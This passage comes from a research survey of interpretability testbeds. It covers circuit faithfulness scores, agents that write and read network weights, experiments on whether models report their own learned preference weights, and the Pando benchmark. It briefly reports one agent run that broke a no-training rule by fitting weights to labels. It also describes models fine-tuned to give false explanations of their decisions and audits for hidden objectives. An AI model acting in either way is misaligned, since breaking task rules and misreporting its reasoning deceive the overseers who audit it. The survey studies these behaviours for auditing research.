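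The replacement signals can be taken from another prompt, averaged over many prompts, or set to zero. The choice matters a lot. The next table combines the results for the ten InterpBench models. "Typical loss" is the median difference in agreement, in percentage points, among the misranked pairs.

| Replacement signal | Known circuit and a rival: misranked | Typical loss | Two rivals: misranked | Typical loss |
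|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 2.8% | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.5 |
| Average | 4.7% | 0.4 | 6.0% | 1.5 |
| Zero | 30.5% | 7.2 | 33.2% | 13.7 |

When signals are replaced with those from another prompt, the score rarely makes a large error in comparing the known circuit with an edited version. When they are replaced with zeros, the score is wrong almost a third of the time. On one of the ten models, the score misranked the known circuit and its rivals 72% of the time, with an average loss of 61 points.

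We can't tell from these figures how often a high-scoring circuit is the known one, because Geng and colleagues judge circuits by their answers, not their parts, but another of their experiments allows a rough limit. They ran four automated methods for finding circuits, each set to return circuits of exactly the same size as the known one. One method, EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, returned 295 distinct circuits for the ten models from different sets of prompts. Their average agreement was at least 99.7% on every model, and on nine of the ten it was higher than the known circuit's. Each model has only one known circuit, so at most ten of the 295 can match it exactly. A nearly perfect score is therefore very weak evidence that a method has found the right set of connections.

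Requiring an exact match may be too strict. To make the known circuits run properly, Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing connection from every component in them, which in one case raised the number of connections from 30 to 587. Many of the added connections probably have little effect, and two circuits that differ only in these may describe the same mechanism. A fairer test would check whether the circuits contain the right components.

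The known circuits' own agreement ranged from 97.3% to 100%, so in some of these models, components that training was supposed to make irrelevant still affect a few answers. This flaw in the testbed is small, but it matters when methods differ by a fraction of a point.

The score misranked 18.0% of circuit pairs on the pretrained language models and 8.7% on InterpBench when both circuits were found by the same method and the signals came from another prompt. Most of these errors were small, with a median loss of 0.67 points on the language models (two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt) and 0.11 points on InterpBench.

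Agreement is also an imperfect measure of which circuit is better. Like the faithfulness score, it comes from running a circuit with signals from another prompt, so those signals can disturb it in the same way. When both scores use the same kind of replacement, some of the disagreement between them must come from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. A circuit can match the probabilities closely and still choose the wrong answer when two answers are nearly tied.

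Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals, because the parts inside a circuit normally receive input from parts outside it and may behave differently when that input changes. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 selections of signals per pair. In 96 cases, a selection reversed the ranking and did so again on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, often just the inputs to a single component. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the errors, but it doesn't provide a better score, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

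The language-model tasks also show the risk of treating a circuit found by hand as the correct answer. In one task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the published circuit agreed with the intact model on only 34% of answers. Three of the four automated methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average. Scoring those methods by their overlap with the published circuit would penalise them for the improvement.

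### Benchmarks without a full answer key

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), mostly covers models whose full mechanism is unknown. It has four tasks and five models. One model is from InterpBench, and the other four are pretrained language models with up to eight billion parameters.

The benchmark has no complete answer key, so it uses two kinds of evidence. For methods that find circuits, it measures faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes and combines the results, so that a method's score doesn't depend on one favorable size. For methods that locate a variable inside a network, it starts from a simple account of how the task could be solved, such as carrying a 1 in an arithmetic task. The tester swaps the supposed carry from one problem into another and checks whether the answer changes as it should. InterpBench trains its models using similar swaps, but the models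 in this benchmark were not trained to contain the variable.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best ways of finding circuits were to estimate each connection's effect or to learn directly which connections to keep. The best method for locating variables was trained on examples of the variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a large number of rarely active features, did no better than plain neurons. The circuit result relies on faithfulness scores and so has the same problems they do, although averaging over circuit sizes may reduce them. The result for variables depends on whether the model solves the task in the assumed way. If it doesn't, a method may fail to find a variable because the model doesn't have one.

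### Agents that write weights in code

Setting a transformer's weights without training used to require an expert or a compiler. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents do it. Each agent received a Python file with an empty function for setting a small transformer's weights. It filled in the function, saw the network's accuracy on 200 examples, and revised the code, usually 30 to 50 times. The agent could not use training of any kind and had to make the structure of the weights understandable to people.

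The 17 tasks included 13 with an exact algorithm, such as multiplying five-digit numbers, sorting digits and putting dates into a standard format. The agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of these twice, and all 26 runs produced a network that got all 2,000 hidden examples right. In most runs, the agent reached full accuracy on the visible examples early and used the rest of the time to make the network smaller. The median size of the smallest perfect network was 166 parameters. Agents based on the weaker models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were about as accurate, but their networks had median sizes of 41,600 and 100,000 parameters.

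One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (A, B) with the difference between the numbers and the smaller of them. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), so the answer is 12. Each step needs three ReLUs. The difference is ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A), and the smaller number is ReLU(B) − ReLU(B − A). The network repeats this block 1,000 times, which is enough for the three-digit numbers in the test but not for all larger ones.

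The agents did less well on four language tasks, which have no known exact solution. They did best at sorting questions into six types, where Opus's network reached 87.3% accuracy on hidden examples. The networks for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer. The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative detects 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a word like "not". This method is easy to understand, but it is nothing like how a trained language model handles sentiment.

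The ban on training relied partly on trust, because the software couldn't stop an agent's code from fitting weights to the data. Mehta and colleagues therefore reran the code on altered data to see whether the weights changed. They found no violations by Opus, though they couldn't check 31 of its 1,334 versions. They excluded one Sonnet run that had fitted its weights to the labels.

As a test of whether the networks were understandable, Opus described the best one for each task in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description alone. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was perfectly accurate, but so was every network in a control group that Opus built without any description. The two groups differed greatly in size. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while those in the control group had 2,043 times as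 many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the originals, and their errors correlated with the originals' at 0.74, against 0.51 for the control group. So the descriptions did convey how the networks work, at least to another copy of the model that wrote them.

This is a promising source of varied testbeds. Each network comes with exact weights, the code that set them and a short description, and an agent can make new ones on request. But many are too small to need an automated method, since a person could read 166 parameters directly. Some also use tricks that training would be unlikely to produce. In a network that reverses the order of three words, attention picks only the best-matching position instead of spreading weight over several. A small change to the scores usually doesn't change which position it picks, so a gradient-based method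 can't reveal how the choice is made. The multiplication network depends on a constant of about 10¹⁷. If a method failed on either network, that would be little evidence of how it would do on a trained one.

These networks may be most useful as blueprints for trained models. A tester could take the algorithm from one of them and train a larger transformer to implement it, as InterpBench does with Tracr's programs. The trained model would have more natural weights and a known set of components. This approach would also multiply the number of known circuits, most of which now come from a limited stock of RASP programs.

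### Language models that read weights

A language model that can write weights might also be able to read them, which would make it an interpretability method. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do both. For example, given only the weights of small networks as text, it named the games that four of them had been trained to play and the shapes that three others had been trained to draw.

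In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, using mostly newly trained networks, more attempts, and grading rules fixed in advance. The table shows how often Claude correctly identified what a network had been trained on.

| What Claude had to name | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which Atari game (four networks) | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
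| Which control task (four networks, 8 inputs and 4 outputs) | 7 of 20 | LunarLander |
| Which control task (four networks, 10 inputs and 5 outputs) | 6 of 20 | a multi-player game |
| Which shape (three networks) | 9 of 15 | handwritten digits |
| Which language (three networks) | 5 of 15 | English |

Claude's wrong answers about the control networks usually named a game whose network had the same size. Kundu had added unused inputs and outputs to these networks to keep their size from revealing the task. The first version happened to match the size of a network for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. The second version matched a different game, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts. In that version, Claude was right all seven times that it mentioned unused inputs and wrong all 21 times that it didn't. It also called every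 language network English, including the ones trained on Python code and romanised Japanese, so its five correct answers there aren't evidence that it could identify the language. One of the nine correct answers about shapes is also doubtful, because Claude described a handwritten digit and mentioned a ring in passing.

Claude did much better on questions about the network itself. In the same language networks, it had to find the attention heads that copy from earlier repetitions in a text. It could multiply the weight matrices but not run the network. In all 15 attempts it included the head that Kundu had identified by running the network, and every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out. This difference makes sense, since the weights fully determine what a network computes, whereas many sets of training data can lead to similar weights. To name the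 data, a reader also has to draw on general knowledge. Similarly, in the linear case, one couldn't infer from the learned weights ½ and ½ that the generating weights were 3 and −2.

The first of Kundu's two main controls was to include ten untrained networks. Claude correctly called all ten untrained, so it does not name a task for every network it sees. However, it often recognised them from the exact range of their starting weights, which is much easier than working out what a network computes.

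The second control was to reorder the hidden units, which changes the list of weights but not the function. Claude named the right Atari game in 6 of 8 attempts on the reordered networks, about the same rate as before. Kundu calls this control close to trivial, because Claude reads a network one input or output at a time, and each input or output still has the same weights in a different order. A stronger control would change what the inputs or outputs mean.

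Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a similar control, also with Claude Opus 5.5, on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Claude named the data set with 90% confidence. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly found from the weights that these four now belonged together, but it still interpreted the outputs by the standard order, which it had taken from memory, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong.

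Ahmed also shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept their values but reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. This is a harder control than an untrained network because the range of the weights no longer reveals the answer. Each test was run only once, so the confidence figures are rough.

Writing weights also relied heavily on memory. Kundu asked Claude to write networks for five games without testing them, and each one turned out to be a known strategy in the form of weights. For CartPole, in which a player moves a cart to keep a pole upright, one network used six non-zero numbers out of 4,610. It computes

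1.0 × position + 1.7 × speed + 19 × angle + 3.5 × rate of tilt

and pushes the cart one way if the sum is positive and the other way if it is negative. All three of Claude's CartPole networks got the maximum score. This one amounts to a linear model with four weights inside a much larger network, which would make a good next test for a method that has passed on a plain linear model.

In both studies, the models also edited the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Claude could test its edits on practice problems and see Qwen's average activations, so it wasn't working from weights alone. Its best edit raised Qwen's score on a set of maths problems from 6.7% to 58.1%. The edit made the word "Wait" less likely and the end of the reasoning more likely. It also scaled down all the output scores, which makes word choice more random, and this scaling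 alone accounted for 28% of the gain. GPT-6 Astra had achieved a similar improvement by removing a direction from two of the middle layers. Different edits can evidently fix the same fault, so a successful edit doesn't show that the editor found the mechanism responsible.

These results affect which known-parameter models to use when the method under test is itself a language model. We know exactly how a network built to find greatest common divisors or balance a pole works, but a language model may recognise the task from the number of inputs and outputs and already know the textbook solution. Networks with random weights, or with outputs in an unfamiliar order, make a much better test because the language model can get the answer only from the network.

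## Language models trained to choose by known numerical weights

Random weights are also useful when a language model has to describe itself instead of another network, because it can't work out the answer from general knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mainly tested whether the models could state the random weights they had learned for the 100 imaginary people. The interpretability method under test is therefore the model's own report, which is checked against the weights estimated by fitting a logistic regression to the model's choices.

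### Asking a model for its weights

Each imaginary person made one kind of choice. For example, the spy Jason Bourne chose between central vacuum systems that differed in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. Plunkett and colleagues drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and calculated which of two options had the higher weighted sum. They trained the models on 50 such choices per person, 5,000 in all, and left the weights out of the training data.

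The researchers collected the reports by showing each model ten new pairs of options per person. For each pair, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, and told it not to say which option it would choose. Each request was a separate conversation, so the model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The researchers then averaged the ten answers for each attribute and compared the averages with the weights the regression recovered.

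| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered weights with generating weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports with recovered weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports with the trained model's recovered weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports with recovered weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The same for preferences nobody had trained in, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
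| The same for preferences nobody had trained in, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The reports were moderately accurate even though the models had not been trained to make them. For comparison, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives a benchmark range of 0.40 to 0.70 when researchers measure people's weights by two different methods.

The original models, which hadn't learned the random weights, serve as a control for reports guessed from common sense. Such a guess would be partly right if, for example, GPT-4o still leaned towards quiet vacuum systems after training, as most people do. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the recovered weights, so such guesses explain very little of the 0.54.

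Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the people, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the halves. They treated the generating weights as correct, although the recovered weights are a better guide to what the models were using. They chose the generating weights to avoid teaching the models to report only how their choices deviated from the intended weights, since those deviations probably reflect common sense.

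The researchers also tested the models on 100 new people for whom the models had learned no weights, and estimated the models' existing preferences from 100 choices per person. Common sense could shape both the choices and the reports, so it can't be ruled out as an explanation for any match between them. The improvement after training on reports is more interesting because that training included nothing about these people.

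Some of the improvement may come from learning how to use the scale. The prompt doesn't say what a negative weight means. A model that avoids noisy vacuum systems could reasonably answer 80, meaning noise matters a lot, when the answer key has −80. Examples of correct reports would teach the model what the sign means and raise the correlation without giving it better access to its weights. Scoring the sizes of the weights separately from their signs would show how much of the improvement this explains.

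### What a linear answer key misses

The training choices follow a weighted sum, but GPT-4o is a deep nonlinear network and may not compute one. The answer key is only an estimate from 50 choices per person, based on the assumption that the model does compute a weighted sum.

People often don't choose by a weighted sum of attributes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, and fitted several choice rules to each person. An ordinary weighted sum best described only 40% of them. The rest used shortcuts. Some decided on a single attribute, some gave equal weight to every attribute they cared about, and others looked only at which option was better on each attribute, ignoring by how much.

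This last shortcut shows how a linear fit can miss a weight that the model uses. Suppose a model has a weight of 3 on floor area and −2 on noise, but takes into account only which of two condos is larger and which is noisier. If the larger condo is also noisier, it scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the other scores 0. If the larger condo is quieter, it scores 3 and the other scores −2. The larger condo wins either way, so noise never affects a choice, and the regression will return a weight near zero for it. If the model reported 3 and −2, it would be describing its own procedure correctly, but the −2 would be marked wrong against the answer key.

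A linear fit also misses interactions, such as floor area counting for less in a noisy building, and changes in the weights from one choice to the next. Morris and colleagues acknowledge both limitations in their own models, though further analyses suggested that neither mattered much for their participants.

The training data for GPT-4o came from a weighted sum without any of these complications, so the model plausibly learned something similar. But 50 examples per person can't rule out other rules that usually lead to the same choice. A tester could fit some of those rules and compare how well each one predicts new choices. The problem would be worse for a model trained on a planted decision tree, which a weighted sum may describe badly.

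### Testing the estimator on simulated choosers

Even if a model does compute a weighted sum, 50 choices might be too few to recover its weights. Cognitive scientists have the same problem with human choices and check their estimators with a procedure called parameter recovery. As Wilson and Collins (2019) describe it in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, the researcher simulates choices from a model with known parameters, runs the estimator on them, and compares the recovered parameters with the known ones. A weak correlation or a consistent bias means either that the code has a bug, which in Wilson and Collins's experience is fairly likely, or that the experiment is too small.

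They also recommend simulating data with parameters in the range obtained from fits to real data, and plotting the results instead of relying on a single correlation. If the recovered parameters are correlated with each other when the known ones aren't, errors in one parameter's estimate are being offset by errors in another's.

In one example, a simulated learner chooses between two slot machines 1,000 times. One of its parameters sets how consistently it picks the machine it currently values more. The estimator recovered this parameter best when its true value was between 1 and 10. At very high values, changing the parameter hardly affects the choices, so they contain little information about it.

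This problem is extreme for Plunkett and colleagues because they set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from a model's choices. If those choices follow a weighted sum, they are separable and don't determine the scale of the weights. The regression gives finite estimates only because it assumes beforehand that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one.

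They don't report a recovery simulation. One that matched their experiment would go as follows:

1. Draw five random weights between −100 and 100 for each of 100 simulated choosers.
2. Give each chooser the same 50 pairs of options that GPT-4o saw for one imaginary person.
3. Have the chooser pick the option with the higher weighted sum every time.
4. Fit the same logistic regression with the same assumption about the coefficients.
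5. Correlate the 500 recovered weights with the 500 known ones.

We can roughly estimate the correlation without running it. One chooser's weights may all be small and another's all large, but the regression will give both sets about the same overall size. With weights drawn this way, that alone limits the correlation to about 0.98, and sampling error lowers it further. If the attributes are independent and the regression is about as precise as least squares, the correlation should be around 0.95.

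This suggests that 50 choices are enough to recover five weights fairly well, and that the regression causes only a minor part of the shortfall in the observed correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. The rest would come from the models, which either didn't learn the weights exactly or didn't always choose by a weighted sum. Morris and colleagues did run simulations for their study of people, and found that they needed many choices to measure nine weights accurately. They used 100, or about 11 per weight, which is close to the ten per weight for GPT-4o.

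A good result would not test the linear assumption, because every simulated chooser satisfies it. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario because the real process behind behaviour is probably more complex than any model fitted to it. A tester could also simulate choosers that use shortcuts or interactions, and measure how much error each departure from the linear rule causes in the regression. This would not show which departures GPT-4o makes.

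### Correcting for measurement error

An imperfect answer key makes accurate reports look worse than they are. If the regression's errors are unrelated to the reports, then

r(reported, recovered) = r(reported, learned) × r(learned, recovered).

Suppose a simulation shows that the recovered weights correlate at 0.90 with the real ones. Dividing GPT-4o's observed correlation of 0.54 by 0.90 then gives an estimated correlation of 0.60 between its reports and its learned weights. Using the rougher estimate of 0.95 instead gives 0.57.

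The divisor has to be the correlation between the recovered weights and the real ones. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* compares parameter recovery to checking a questionnaire's internal consistency, but the two give different numbers. If a tester fitted the regression separately to two sets of choices and the two sets of recovered weights correlated at 0.90, the right divisor would be the square root of 0.90, or about 0.95, because both sets of weights would contain errors.

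The study's results limit how large the correction can be. If the regression's errors are also unrelated to the generating weights, the recovered weights can't match the generating weights better than they match the learned ones. The correlation between recovered and learned weights must then be at least 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the corrected accuracy of the models' reports is at most 0.64 and 0.57, respectively. Random error in the recovered weights therefore explains only a small part of the reports' inaccuracy.

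The correction doesn't work for systematic errors. In the condo example, the regression misses the weight on noise every time, no matter how many choices it's fitted to. A simulation with linear choosers wouldn't reveal this, because it would give a high correlation, and so a small correction, even though the answer key was badly wrong.

### Repeating the test on open models

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public, to look for the mechanism as well. The researchers used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They left the original weights alone and trained small additional matrices, called adapters, in each layer. They also improved the estimator by using the probability the model gave to each option, which contains more information than its choice alone, and they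 used just 16 decisions per person.

All five sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between recovered and generating weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new weights. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with the recovered weights, and nobody has explained why.

A version of the largest model with better-tuned training settings gave the clearest result. After 1,000 training steps, its recovered weights correlated with the generating weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the recovered weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained on reports. Atkinson and colleagues chose these settings from 15 random combinations partly because they led to accurate reports, so the 0.83 is evidence that such accuracy is possible,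 but not that it is typical.

The delay may not be general. When the researchers let the same model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. In 15 training runs on Google's Gemma-4, only runs with the 31-billion-parameter version produced both good choices and accurate reports, and in those runs both improved together.

To find out where the models stored the weights, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters from successive layers. The model with accurate reports depended on layers five or six places earlier than the one with inaccurate reports. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, which made its reports much more accurate than training all 40. Training only later layers gave reports with correlations near or below zero. They hypothesize that a model can report its weights only if it stores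 them early enough for its existing language machinery to use.

They also tested whether the same parts of a model produce both its choices and its reports. They compared 32 pairs of small adapters, each trained on one new person. One adapter in each pair was added to the 1,000-step model and the other to the 3,000-step model. They used a version of integrated gradients to score how much each part of an adapter mattered for choices and for reports. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

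Because attribution scores only approximate the effect of changing a model, the researchers also switched on just the matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the adapter's effect, which is good evidence that their choices and reports have more in common. However, all the accurate reporters were built on the model with longer training, which could itself explain the difference. Within the 1,000-step model alone, the people whose weights it reported more accurately also had more similar scores, but the correlation was only 0.20.

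### Whether accurate reports show introspection

Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Two of them, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, describe the main difficulty in a 2025 post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Training a model on choices might change how it chooses and separately store a description of how it chooses. The model's report would then be accurate without depending on the weights it uses to choose. Similarly, a text file listing a linear model's weights could be accurate, but it would be wrong as soon as somebody changed a weight in the model.

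The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that a single description could produce both the choices and the reports. A model writing dialogue for Spider-Man can use what it has learned about the character to have him praise justice in one scene and turn down a villain in another. Training might give GPT-4o a description of Jason Bourne's taste in vacuum systems, which it uses both to choose for him and to state his weights. The evidence of shared parts from Atkinson and colleagues makes the text-file explanation less likely for their accurate reporters, but it fits the single-description explanation well.

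Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, and it must come from a representation of those states, not just from the states themselves. In another kind of introspection test, they found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as models that were supposedly reporting on their own activations. They say the GPT-4o experiment has strong controls against explanations based on the input alone, since nothing in the prompt reveals the random weights, but note that its results may still reflect stored self-knowledge.

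*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view, citing research in which a model learned to take risks through a single vector added to its activations and could still describe itself as risk-seeking. The paper infers that this kind of self-awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But the vector could also change a description that the model uses for both its choices and its reports, so the result doesn't settle whether introspection is involved.

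*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a more practical standard, that a model's reports be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same or less computation. GPT-4o's original reports probably fail this standard. An outsider could instead use the ten queries per person to observe ten choices, then add up, for each attribute, how much more of it the chosen options had than the rejected ones. If the model computes a weighted sum and the attributes are independent, these totals should correlate with its weights at roughly 0.75. That is well above the original reports' 0.54 and about the same as the correlation for reports after further training.

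People did better in a related comparison. Morris and colleagues paid observers to study another person's choices and estimate that person's weights. The people who made the choices described their own weights more accurately than the observers did, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. But the observers had to judge by eye, and a regression on the same choices would have scored higher than both groups because the researchers measured accuracy against weights fitted to those choices.

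Someone who only wants to know a model's weights may not care whether its reports count as introspection, as long as they stay accurate when the weights change. The most direct test would be to alter the weights a model uses for its choices, without retraining it or changing any stored description of them, and see whether its report changes to match. For GPT-4o, the tester would first have to find where those weights are, which the report was supposed to make unnecessary.

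## Language models trained on known decision rules

An auditor who can question a model may not need to look inside it. If a model recommends only used cars, for example, an auditor could learn this by asking. An auditor who also uses an interpretability tool could then credit the tool with a discovery that a question would have produced. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark that controls whether asking a model reveals how it decides.

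### 720 models with random rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to answer yes or no to one of three questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Every input has ten fields. For cars, five fields have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. Each copy learned its own planted rule, a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. One tree of depth 1 gives "yes" for cars from 2010 or earlier and "no" for newer ones. A tree of depth 4 tests four fields on every path and has 16 endpoints.

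A third of the models learned to give only the answer. Another third learned to add a correct reason that names the fields in the rule. The rest learned to add a false reason, taken from a second random tree that shares no fields with the real one.

An agent receives each model's answers to ten random inputs, usually along with one tool's output on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 turns this evidence into a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 further inputs. The score is the share of these predictions that match the fine-tuned model's answers, not those of its planted tree. Zhong and colleagues discarded any model that followed its tree on less than 95% of new inputs.

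To test whether asking works, they make the model continue the text "yes, because" or "no, because" and give the agent the result.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Let D be the ten labelled examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Write Acc\*(D, V) for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses D, V and X, and Acc\*(D, V, W) for the best one that also uses W. Zhong and colleagues prove that

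0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input can learn about the answer from the tool's output. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, this quantity is zero, and no tool can improve the best prediction.

The proof considers the best predictor, which picks the likelier answer. The tool can therefore raise the predictor's accuracy by at most the average amount it changes the predictor's probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds this average change in terms of the information the tool provides.

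For example, suppose the examples leave the probability of "yes" at 50%, and the tool's output moves it to 60% or 40%, equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The output provides about 0.020 natural units of information, so the bound on the gain is 10.03 percentage points, just above the actual gain of 10. If the probability instead starts at 80% and moves to 90% or 70%, the output provides more information, about 0.032 natural units, but accuracy doesn't improve because the prediction is "yes" either way.

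The bound applies only to the best possible predictor. GPT-5.1 may overlook something in the ten examples that a tool's output then makes clear, which would raise the agent's score without adding any information. Pando holds the examples fixed, which makes the comparison between tools fair but doesn't rule this out.

### What the tools added

The main tools work as follows:

- Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" is to each word of the input, and adds up the results for each field. RelP (relevance patching) is a version that changes how the gradient passes back through the network.
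- The logit lens translates activations from each layer into words, as though they came from the last layer.
- The sparse autoencoder tool lists the features that most affect the answer, each with a short, automatically written label.
- Circuit tracing draws a graph of how similar features influence one another and the answer.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent for the three groups of models. The last column gives the F1 score, also in percent, for naming the right fields when the models had learned no explanations.

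| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation | False explanation | Correct explanation | Fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 78.4 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 75.5 | 72.8 | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 63.2 |
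| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 60.2 |

When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked better than any tool. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, and no other tool reliably helped. The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy are about ±2 points.

Even the gradient methods' gains need careful interpretation. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple search that generated 200,000 random trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1% on the models without explanations and 78.5% on those with false explanations, where RelP scored 78.7%. The search had the advantage of being restricted to trees, the correct form of rule, but it used no information from inside the models. GPT-5.1 clearly could have inferred more from the ten answers.

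The field scores are better evidence that gradients reveal something new. RelP beat the tree search by about 10 points at naming the right fields, and its lead over an agent with no tool grew with depth, reaching 23 points for trees of depth 4. Its lead in accuracy at that depth was less than 4 points (60.8% against 57.2%), partly because ten examples can't cover 16 endpoints. If the endpoints are equally common, about 52% of new inputs reach one that no example reached. So even someone who knew every field and threshold, and guessed at the unseen endpoints, would score about 74%.

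Single results on the deeper trees are unreliable. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP agent five times on one model with a tree of depth 3, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a model with a tree of depth 1, its accuracy was 100% every time. Averaging over 240 models removes most of this variation.

Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the pipeline. It tested 78 variants, including several with sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, but its final version still relied on RelP and was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than plain RelP.

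### Fields that are present and fields that matter

A tool can give a field a high score because the field matters to the decision, or because the tool always scores that field highly. To separate these possibilities, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores for the five two-valued fields in 80 car models they could predict from the field's name. They then added the field's value as a predictor, and finally whether the field was part of that model's rule. The table shows the share of the variation that each step explains.

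| Tool | Name of field | Value, in addition | In the rule, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, most active features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder, features unusual for the context | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

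RelP gave a car's colour an average score of 10.0 when colour was in the rule and 1.8 when it wasn't. The autoencoder tool that looks for unusual features returned an average of 123 labels mentioning the car's condition when condition was in the rule and 110 when it wasn't. It didn't mention colour in either case. An agent reading those labels would learn only what it already knew, that the input describes a car in some condition.

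Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the decision, while the other tools mostly show how the model represents the task. This explains well why the agents got so little help from those tools. It's weaker evidence about what the activations contain, because for the logit lens and the autoencoders the analysis counts information only when it appears as the name of a field. The features ranked by gradient almost never had labels that mentioned a car's fields, so their near-zero scores could be due to the labels rather than the features.

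The benchmark also suits gradient methods unusually well. Each field has its own words in the input, so adding up the gradients over those words gives a score for exactly what the agent needs to find. If a decision depended on something like the tone of a whole letter, there would be no specific set of words whose gradients could be added up.

### Does failure on an easy test predict failure on a hard one?

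Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results put a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. If tools perform poorly on short rules about named fields, they are unlikely to find a hidden objective in a large model whose designers never wrote down a list of fields. The argument is reasonable if every difference between Pando and a real audit makes the real audit harder. Many do, but some could make Pando harder.

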